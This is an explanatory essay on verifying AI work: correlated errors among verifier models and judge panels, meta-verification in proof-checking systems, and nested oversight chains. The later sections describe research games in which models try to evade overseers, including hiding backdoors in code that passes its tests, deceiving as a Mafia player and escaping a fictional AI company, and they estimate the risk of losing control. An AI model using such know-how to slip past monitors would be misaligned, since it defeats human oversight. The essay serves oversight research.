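Say the first and second verifiers agree on 74% of patches, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The three products of edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so *e*₁² = 0.64 and *e*₁ = 0.8. The first verifier is 90% accurate, and the same calculation gives 80% and 70% for the others. (The equations also hold if all three edges are negative, so somebody has to assume that the verifiers are usually right.)

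Dawid and Skene's full method estimates each verifier's rates of false acceptance and false rejection separately. It can start with the majority verdicts as provisional answers, estimate each verifier's error rates from them, reweight the votes using those rates, and repeat until the estimates stabilize.

Now suppose all three verifiers are 80% accurate, but the first two are copies of one model and always give the same verdict. They agree with each other on 100% of patches, and each agrees with the third on 68%. The equations then give an estimated accuracy of 100% for each copy and 68% for the third verifier. Because the copies always agree, the method overestimates their accuracy and underestimates that of the only independent verifier. Collecting more patches would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

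People still assume that verifiers are independent because modelling their dependence is hard. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) assumes independence to avoid estimating a probability for each of the 2ᵐ possible patterns of verdicts from *m* yes-or-no verifiers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) instead models the dependence between judges. That can help when some judges are copies of one another and sometimes disagree with the rest, but not when every judge makes the same mistake. As *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out, a measure of uncertainty based on split votes is zero for any unanimous panel, even if the panel is wrong.

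### What shared errors cost

Verifiers have *correlated errors* if they make mistakes on the same items more often than they would by chance. Suppose two verifiers each accept 10% of faulty patches. If their errors are independent, 1% of faulty patches get past both. If they always fail together, 10% get past both, and the second verifier catches no faulty patches that the first misses.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the verifiers' false acceptance rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then both accept a faulty item with probability

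*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

For two verifiers with 10% error rates, this is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Correlation of errors | Faulty patches both accept | Share of the first verifier's false acceptances that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 more than triples the rate of joint failure. Calculating the correlation requires an answer key, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without one. They ask both models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses the error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

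In a test of 15 models with public weights, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone proved that at least 11% were false. Checking for contradictions is least useful for the most consistent models, because they seldom contradict themselves even when they are wrong.

### Programs written by separate teams

Engineers faced this problem long before AI judges existed. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

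*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

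Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. In one shared mistake, some students tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them was zero, but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Programs from different universities shared faults, and Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

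They cautioned that one small problem couldn't settle the matter and that N-version programming might still be worthwhile. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents from several developers, writing in three programming languages. Forty-eight of their 69 attempts passed the entry tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, against about 115 expected. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing those points, and the two circles are not always the same.

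Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. But the worst 5% of trios all failed about 419 times, almost as often as a single program at the 95th percentile of failures. Voting removed failures that only one program in a trio had, but not those that at least two of the three shared.

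*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When the programs came from a single model, the figure was below 30%.

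### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of yes-or-no items by chance, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike they are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure that corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so two such models that matched on 91% of items would score (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

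In one study of 130 models, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them. Nine models also marked other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, after allowing for those models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate. These are correlations from multiple-choice tests, so they don't prove that similarity causes the generous marks.

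Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion from more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time.

Agreement should be stronger evidence of correctness when there are many possible wrong answers. Two verifiers that wrongly approve a patch always agree, but two models that get a calculation wrong may get different numbers. According to *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), consensus identifies right answers well when the models' wrong answers differ, but it can't detect a wrong answer that every model gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models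 was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Nine judges and two votes

People who doubt a single AI judge often use a panel instead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what a panel adds, using nine models from seven developers. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the answer key.

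A standard formula converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones: *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote on this task and slightly better on another.

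Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Step-by-step reasoning made the models' errors more correlated.

A panel of verifiers can be useful even when its members' votes aren't independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates that 21 judge set-ups used to check product data were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual judge. Users of a panel also don't need to know which member is best, which they can't find out without an answer key. But they shouldn't treat a 21–0 vote as 21 independent confirmations of the result.

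### Finding verifiers that fail differently

Using models from different developers usually reduces the correlation, but not by much. In *SynthAVE*, it was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different developers. Choosing only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.9 effective votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

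Lower correlation between verifiers may not make up for a loss of accuracy. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' comparisons, choosing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Their formula shows how a higher error rate can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. Two verifiers with 10% error rates and a correlation of 0.36 both accept 4.2% of faulty items. If one is replaced by a verifier with a 15% error rate and the correlation drops to 0.26, the share rises to 4.3%.

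Changing the method has also been disappointing when the new method is still an AI model judging the same text. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' answers with *probes*, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes reduced shared false acceptances from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate, and their errors were just as correlated. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Disagreements among the human raters might explain part of that overlap.

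*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), however, provides some evidence that different judges make different errors. It reports that the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by only 20.6% on coding tasks and 16.1% on research tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the other two sometimes missed skipped steps. But this low overlap doesn't establish independence, because independent judges could overlap even less. If overlap means the number of items both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two independent judges would overlap by about 5% if each had a 10% error rate, and by about 18% if each had a 30% error rate.

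Mixing models with people and programs is more promising, because each can use different evidence. A test suite runs the code, while a reviewer reads it and considers what customers want. The maintainers in METR's study objected to many patches that had passed the tests, so their review clearly added something. Kohli estimates that panels of people have roughly twice as many effective votes as the AI panel, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable and uses their own majority vote as the answer key. But people help only if they are accurate enough, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment they were seldom right where the model was wrong.

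Even very different verifiers can miss the same error if they share a specification. If the payment company's requirements omit refunds, code that mishandles refunds may pass the tests and both the model's and the engineer's reviews. Separate proof checkers have the same weakness because they all check the same formal statement.

A second verifier model could still be worth buying for the payment company. In the invented batch, the first model accepted ten of the 50 faulty patches it received. Suppose a second model also accepts 20% of faulty patches, the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and a patch needs both approvals. About four faulty patches would then get through, compared with two if the errors were independent. Together, the models would also reject about 63 sound patches, up from 38 with the first model alone, assuming their errors on sound patches have the same correlation.

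The company can't learn that correlation from how often the models agree, so it needs to test them on patches it knows are faulty. It should count how many of those patches all its verifiers accept instead of relying on correlations between pairs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that, on open-ended mathematics and coding tasks, pairwise correlations understated by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 how often every model failed together.

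## Verifier models that check other verifier models

A *meta-verifier* is a verifier that judges another verifier's verdict or the reasons for it. The payment company could have a second model read the first model's report instead of reading every patch afresh, which would repeat the first model's work. If the first model rejects a patch because line 212 adds refunds instead of subtracting them, the meta-verifier only has to look at line 212.

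Stacking verifiers is most useful if each layer has an easier job than the one it checks. That is plausible when the next layer only has to confirm a reported fault, which Leike argued is much easier than finding one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes confirmation easier still by prompting a model that checks a mathematical proof to quote the passage it objects to, explain why it fails, and show how this undermines the conclusion.

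A report that a patch has no faults doesn't point to any line, so anyone checking the report has to search the whole patch again, which is as hard as the first search.

### The right score for the wrong reason

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, used a meta-verifier to train a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. They began with a verifier. Experts scored a set of proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they had fatal errors. The verifier learned to write an analysis listing a proof's faults and then give a score. Its reward was

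*R*_format × *R*_score,

where *R*_format is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and *R*_score is 1 minus the difference between the verifier's score and the experts'.

Suppose experts scored a proof 0 because its third step divides by zero. A verifier that also scores it 0, but cites the correct fifth step as the error, earns the full reward. This training therefore doesn't discourage the verifier from reporting nonexistent errors in flawed proofs.

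Experts therefore scored some of the verifier's analyses as well, according to whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on these expert scores and added its own score to the verifier's reward:

*R*_format × *R*_score × *R*_meta.

If the meta-verifier gives the analysis that blames the fifth step a 0, the whole reward is now 0.

The average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier measured that quality, and training had rewarded the verifier for analyses the meta-verifier rated highly. Some of the rise may come from analyses that get higher ratings without being more accurate. Experts could have settled this by grading a sample of analyses from before and after that training. *CAPE* (2025), which uses the same product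 of three rewards, reports that meta-verification cut invented faults from 19% to 4%.

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* because they compared verifiers with experts. They trained one verifier on whether its verdicts were right and another on whether its reasons were right too. The verifier trained on both recognised 72.1% of invalid proofs, compared with 67.3% for the other, and they performed almost equally on valid proofs. The test had only 94 proofs, so the gap amounts to fewer than five proofs.

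They also found that models still often give right verdicts for poor reasons. In a set of 888 proofs that experts had analysed, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. When its reasons also had to match the experts', the figure fell to 55.1%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons. Across 11 models, the average drop was 12.3 percentage points.

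### Labels without people

As DeepSeek's model got better at writing proofs, its mistakes got subtler and experts took longer to label them. Shao and colleagues had been giving the experts several AI-written analyses of each proof to speed up the work. They realised that an expert who reads such an analysis and decides whether its objections are real is doing meta-verification, which they already had a model for. They automated the labelling as follows:

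1. The verifier writes *n* separate analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault *m* times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses giving the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no reported fault survives, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, the proof goes to experts or is thrown away.

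Suppose *n* = 8, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2 (invented values), and three analyses score a proof 0 while the other five find nothing wrong. If the meta-verifier confirms two of the three, the label is 0. If it confirms one, the proof gets no automatic label. If it confirms none, the label is 1.

This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but they don't give the rate of agreement.

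The verifier and meta-verifier complement each other. Suppose a verifier finds the flaw in a flawed proof 30% of the time and invents one in a sound proof 5% of the time. If it analyzes each proof 16 times independently, and any reported flaw is enough to reject the proof, it catches 99.7% of the flawed proofs but also rejects 56% of the sound ones. Adding a meta-verifier that dismisses 90% of invented flaws and 10% of real ones reduces the share of sound proofs rejected to 8%, while the system still catches 99.3% of the flawed ones.

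The meta-verifier directly reduces false rejections. This makes it practical to use stricter verifiers, which reduce false acceptances. Stricter verifiers need this filter because they can also reject correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to find errors flagged up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

Some labeling mistakes do little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for verifiers whose mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, such mistakes multiply the training signal by 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. With rates of 20% and 10%, 70% of the signal remains, and it still points in the right direction. But the formula doesn't cover blind spots, such as the verifier's failure to notice time-zone errors in the earlier example.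 Training can encourage the errors a verifier overlooks.

### Where the checking stops

The automatic procedure labels a proof 0 only after the verifier has reported a fault and the meta-verifier has confirmed it. Both models learned their standards from experts' scores and written marking rules, which nothing else in the training checks. The experts and the rules are therefore the explicit points in the design where verification stops.

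When all *n* analyses find nothing wrong, the label is 1 and the meta-verifier doesn't check them. The verifier is then the last layer in the very cases where a false acceptance would occur. Likewise, a meta-verifier at the payment company that checked only rejections might recover many of the 38 sound patches that the first model rejected, but it would never check the ten faulty ones that the model accepted.

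The two layers are also not fully separate. Shao and colleagues also trained the improved verifier on the meta-verifier's data, so one model can do both jobs. If that model treats a false theorem as true, it may accept a proof that uses the theorem and also reject an objection to the theorem in an analysis of that proof.

*Grading the Graders* (2026) traces every verification failure it catalogued to what the verdict was based on, not to poor judging. One verifier passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model it was checking had given it the wrong subproblems. "Trust recursion" is the paper's term for cases where a verifier has to confirm a condition set by the model under test.

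DeepSeek's system did have one test outside this loop, in which experts marked its best proofs from three contests. They found it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

### What 64 passed checks show

For these contests, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times, and rewrote the most promising ones to fix the faults it had found. It stopped after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote the proofs and did all the checking.

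If each check independently had a 30% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about once in eight billion tries. But suppose 2% of flawed proofs contain a mistake that this model never recognises. Out of 500 flawed proofs, the expected number that pass would then be:

| Checks a proof must pass | Accepted if every flaw is catchable | Accepted if 2% of flaws always escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
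| 1 | 350 | 353 |
| 4 | 120 | 128 |
| 8 | 29 | 38 |
| 16 | 2 | 12 |
| 64 | 0 | 10 |

The last 48 checks remove fewer than two proofs. The other ten would pass a thousand checks.

Real flaws presumably range from obvious to nearly invisible, which *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) allows for. If a flaw's chance *s* of being caught is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the share of flawed proofs that survive *k* checks is

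∫₀¹ (1 − *s*)ᵏ d*s* = 1/(*k* + 1).

With 64 checks, 1.5% of flawed proofs would still get through, and halving that would take about 65 more checks. The paper proves a general version, in which the error rate falls as a power of the number of checks instead of exponentially, but tests the theory only on synthetic data.

Kong and colleagues' results indicate how far real checks are from independent. They used *pessimistic verification*, which rejects a proof if any check reports an error. One check by their verifier recognised 77.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 81.4% of valid ones. Eight checks recognised 85.0% of invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of valid ones. If the checks had been independent, with the same error rates on every proof, eight of them would have caught almost all the invalid proofs and accepted only 19% of the valid ones. Repetition caught more invalid proofs and rejected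 only slightly more valid ones, but about two thirds of the invalid proofs missed by one check were still missed by eight.

The repeated checks can cover different parts of a proof. In one method from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), the verifier reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. This worked better than rereading the whole proof each time.

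DeepSeek's contest results are some evidence against large blind spots. Experts judged that its model fully solved 20 of the 24 problems in three contests, and all 20 proofs had passed 64 checks. On the other four problems, the model typically identified the real faults in its own work. But even if no wrong proof passed, 20 successes only rule out an error rate above about 14% among proofs that pass.

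The search can also produce more than 8,000 candidate proofs for one problem, which gives a blind spot many chances to let a wrong proof through. If one wrong proof in 1,000 could pass all 64 checks, a search that never found a correct proof would probably reach one of these and stop there. The results on the four unsolved problems suggest that such proofs were rarer than one in 1,000.

### A refuted proof with 24 perfect scores

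*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge et al., 2026) describes a system modelled on DeepSeek's that scored 30 out of 42 points in the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required. The training data included about 52,000 examples of meta-verification, but the competition system had no meta-verifier. Two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 judgments.

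They later compared this panel with alternatives on 300 proofs, mostly difficult ones. A jury of three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decided which proofs were correct.

| Who judged the proof | Full marks needed | False acceptances | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained by reinforcement learning | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
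| Version trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Training one model in two ways produced versions that made different errors, so one could catch errors the other missed. The version trained on examples accepted eight incorrect proofs, and the other trained version rejected six of them. The original model, which is more lenient, would have rejected only two.

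The panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury found fault with two. One had a minor error, and the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached an answer that a counterexample refutes. Each of the three versions had given this second proof full marks all eight times, so no voting rule over those 24 judgments could have rejected it. The false acceptance rate was only 1.1%, but one of the 25 accepted proofs was badly wrong.

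Rejecting 81% of correct proofs was tolerable because rejected proofs stayed in the pool, where the system could improve them or still submit them. A payment company that lost 81% of its sound patches would soon switch the verifier off. A meta-verifier might recover many of the rejected proofs. In Kong and colleagues' tests, 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections came from treating trivial matters as real errors, a mistake that a meta-verifier should find fairly easy to spot.

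The jury's verdicts may also be wrong. On the IMO problems, the panel and the jury both estimated a total of about 32 points. This exceeded the official score entirely because of two problems on which the official markers gave one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot shared by the models, even though the jury's members came from three other developers. The panel at least accepted neither proof, but the table's error rates may be too low if the jury also overrated the proofs used to calculate them.

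### Whether each layer has an easier job

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether a critique is easier to check than to produce. They gave 32 graduates multiple-choice questions on five subjects. Some people answered the questions, others reviewed pairs of answers, and others reviewed pairs of reviews. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the answers to 83% for the reviews and 91% for the reviews of reviews, and each task took about 15 minutes.

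But people at the higher levels could also draw on more of other people's work. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote among first-level reviewers using the same total effort. Reviewing the reviews beat that vote by 4 percentage points in mathematics and by 0 to 2.6 points in the other four subjects. With 64 questions per subject, the largest gain is fewer than three questions.

A third level raised accuracy further in both subjects tested with human-written reviews, but lowered it in three of four experiments with AI-written reviews. The models, which were small and are now old, did worse than people at this kind of task. When two models each received a pair of wrong answers or reviews, they reached the right answer only 1% to 14% of the time.

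*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) compared adding a second layer of checking with repeating the first. The study had one model check each step of mathematical solutions, trained smaller verifiers on the results, and scored these verifiers on a benchmark with human labels. Verifiers trained on single checks scored 63.9. The score rose to 65.8 when the model criticised and revised its own check, and to 67.5 when it instead checked each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. The vote used more computation, so the comparison isn't equal. But adding self-criticism to another kind of vote raised the score by only 0.3 points for one type of verifier and lowered it by 1.3 for another.

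Results from Kong and colleagues show that meta-verification can be easy when the model has an expert analysis to compare against. When gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, checked proofs, it recognised only 38.7% of the invalid ones. As a meta-verifier, it marked other models' analyses against the experts' own analysis of each proof, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has to judge new proofs without an expert analysis.

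A third layer would have to look at line 212 again to judge whether the meta-verifier was right about it. This wouldn't be much easier than the meta-verifier's own task, which already avoids searching the whole patch. A third layer might catch the meta-verifier's random errors, but taking a majority of *m* assessments already does that. A third layer also couldn't catch a flaw that no analysis had mentioned.

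Changing what the verifier has to do may help more. Sun (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, using 21 research-level proofs that experts had judged. A model that simply read each proof caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed presented false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in a rigorous-looking form. Sun then required the model to write out every step, back every outside theorem with a proof or a precise citation, and re-examine each suspected flaw before rejecting a proof. This version rejected all ten invalid proofs, but failed to verify three of the 11 valid ones because it lacked knowledge of conventions that experts in the field take for granted, and re-examining its objections couldn't supply that knowledge.

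People who have time for only a few checks can aim them at known blind spots. In a simulation in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026), a perfect auditor who checked a random 40% of items lowered the error rate users would see from 25% to only 22%, because most of the audits fell on items the verifier could already judge. Four verifiers with independent blind spots lowered it to 14%, but required four times as much verification. If planted bugs show that the payment company's verifier often misses time-zone errors, the engineer will probably catch more faults by reading the patches that handle dates than by reading a random one in ten. The company would still need some random reviews to discover blind spots that nobody has thought to test for.

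## Each generation of models vouching for the next

Whenever the payment company upgrades its coding agent, its engineers need new faulty patches to test the verifier model again. That works as long as they can write, or at least recognise, the kinds of fault the new agent produces. Once they can't, they might ask the old agent, which they have come to rely on, to check the new one. If the new agent passes, it can check its own successor. This is *nested oversight*, and the argument for it has three premises:

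1. People can establish that some first model is trustworthy.
2. A trustworthy model, working with people, can establish whether a slightly stronger model is trustworthy.
3. People can repeat this step until they reach a model as strong as they want.

If all three hold, people can justifiably rely on models whose work they could never check themselves. The argument resembles a proof by induction, except that each step holds with some probability rather than with certainty, and that probability may fall as the models get stronger.

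The step also has to pass on both the ability to do good work and the ability to judge it. An agent that writes honest, excellent patches may still be a poor judge of its successor's patches. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes a similar point about AI agents that do safety research: if a new agent will help assess the one after it, people must also ask whether they can assess the new agent's research well enough.

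### Two proposals from 2018

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, a way to train a model on questions that are too hard for a person to answer alone:

1. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines their answers.
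3. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly.
4. The person starts again with copies of the improved model.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions they could have answered without help. Once the model has learned to answer those, the person can use copies of it to answer slightly harder ones. At each step, the person and the copies together only have to be a little better than a single copy.

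Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one, the model received a table that sends each of 64 items to another position, and had to give an item's position after up to 64 moves. A 64-move question can be split into two 32-move questions. The model learned the five tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the researchers had picked tasks with a known way to split every question, and they acknowledge that the results don't show whether people could split messy real questions.

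Amplification also doesn't check what the model has become, and a trained model may solve problems quite differently from how the person split them up. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) therefore describes a version in which the person, with the model's help, also oversees the model each time training changes it. Together they are more capable than one copy of the model, but much of their ability comes from the model they are examining, so they will probably share many of its blind spots.

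In *recursive reward modelling*, the other proposal, people judge results instead of splitting questions. They train a first agent on tasks they can evaluate, and that agent then helps them evaluate the next agent's work. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and people can train the assistants separately.

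The assistants have to evaluate every aspect of the work that matters. If nobody assesses whether a story's ending makes sense, the new agent can write one that doesn't without losing reward. People also do a smaller share of the evaluation with each round. The paper left open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger mistakes in the next or whether training can dampen them.

### Four games between overseers and evaders

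In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify the step from one generation of models to the next. They had language models play games in which a *Guard* tries to oversee a *Houdini*, and the Houdini tries to evade that oversight.

| Game | The Houdini's aim | The Guard's job | Effect of greater general ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Survive as the one secret Mafia player among six | Five villagers discuss and vote on whom to eliminate | Both sides improve, Guards faster |
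| Debate | Two debaters each defend an assigned answer | Pick the right answer after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault that passes the program's tests but gives a wrong output on a chosen input | Inspect the code for hidden behaviour | Both sides improve, Houdinis much faster |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company over five simulated months | Prevent the escape, with a third model as narrator and referee | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly |

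The results for Backdoor Code are less alarming than they look. Stronger models more often managed to write a working backdoor, but those backdoors were no harder to spot.

Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them predicts who will win. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

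*p* = 1/(1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat while models are too weak to play, rise with general ability, and level off once models play perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly fit this pattern.

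For nested oversight, they divided the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the final Houdini into *n* equal steps. Each Houdini that a Guard successfully oversees becomes the next Guard. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how well a Guard performs against a Houdini of the *same* general ability. The table applies their formula to a gap of 1,000 points, assuming that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability.

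| Steps | Success if Guards have a 600-point advantage over equally able Houdinis | Success if neither side has an advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 41% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.004% |
| 20 | 44% | Under 0.0001% |

If Guards have no advantage, overseeing even an exact equal succeeds only half the time, so taking smaller steps can't help. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is then best. If Guards have an overwhelming advantage, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap.

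They then used the ratings from their own games to estimate the best achievable success rate at a gap of 400 points. The estimates were 9.4% for Wargames, 10.0% for Backdoor Code, 13.5% for Mafia and 51.7% for Debate. The rates generally fall as the gap grows. In every game except Backdoor Code, the best number of steps rises with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but one step is best again at wider gaps because Houdinis have gained so much on Guards.

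At this gap, the judges in Debate would hardly do better than guessing. Debate seems to do far better than the other games because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, while random players almost never win the others.

These percentages are poor forecasts for any real plan. The experiments date from early 2025, and the strongest of the 14 models was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so the 400-point results are extrapolated from the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues also point out that they measured single steps and multiplied the results, though failures at different steps may be connected. They told models to deceive instead of training them to, and an AI that describes an escape well in a role-play might not manage a real one.

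If the Guard wins a game by finding a backdoor, the company learns that the new model plants backdoors, but this doesn't make the model trustworthy. Somebody still has to retrain or replace it to get a trustworthy next Guard, and the games don't test whether this works.

### How small failure rates add up

Under the product formula, a long chain can be unreliable even when each step is quite reliable. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a chain of ten succeeds about 60% of the time and a chain of twenty about 36%. For 99% confidence in a chain of ten, each step has to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

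Testing would require about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to support a figure like 99.9%. In each trial, one model would assess a stronger one, and people would have to know the right verdict. Developers could create some of these trials by planting flaws in models, as Anthropic did for its auditing teams, but 3,000 realistic ones would be very expensive.

Engels and colleagues add that a developer may face the same risk repeatedly. If each new round of nested oversight has a 10% chance of ending in a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding that outcome falls below one half after seven rounds.

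All these calculations assume that the chain never recovers from a failed step. If it can recover, the probability levels off, as in Atkinson and Peijnenburg's chains of reasons. Suppose that a trustworthy model leads to a trustworthy successor 95% of the time, and that an untrustworthy one does so half the time because people or other tools catch the problem. The probability that the latest model is trustworthy then settles at about 91%.

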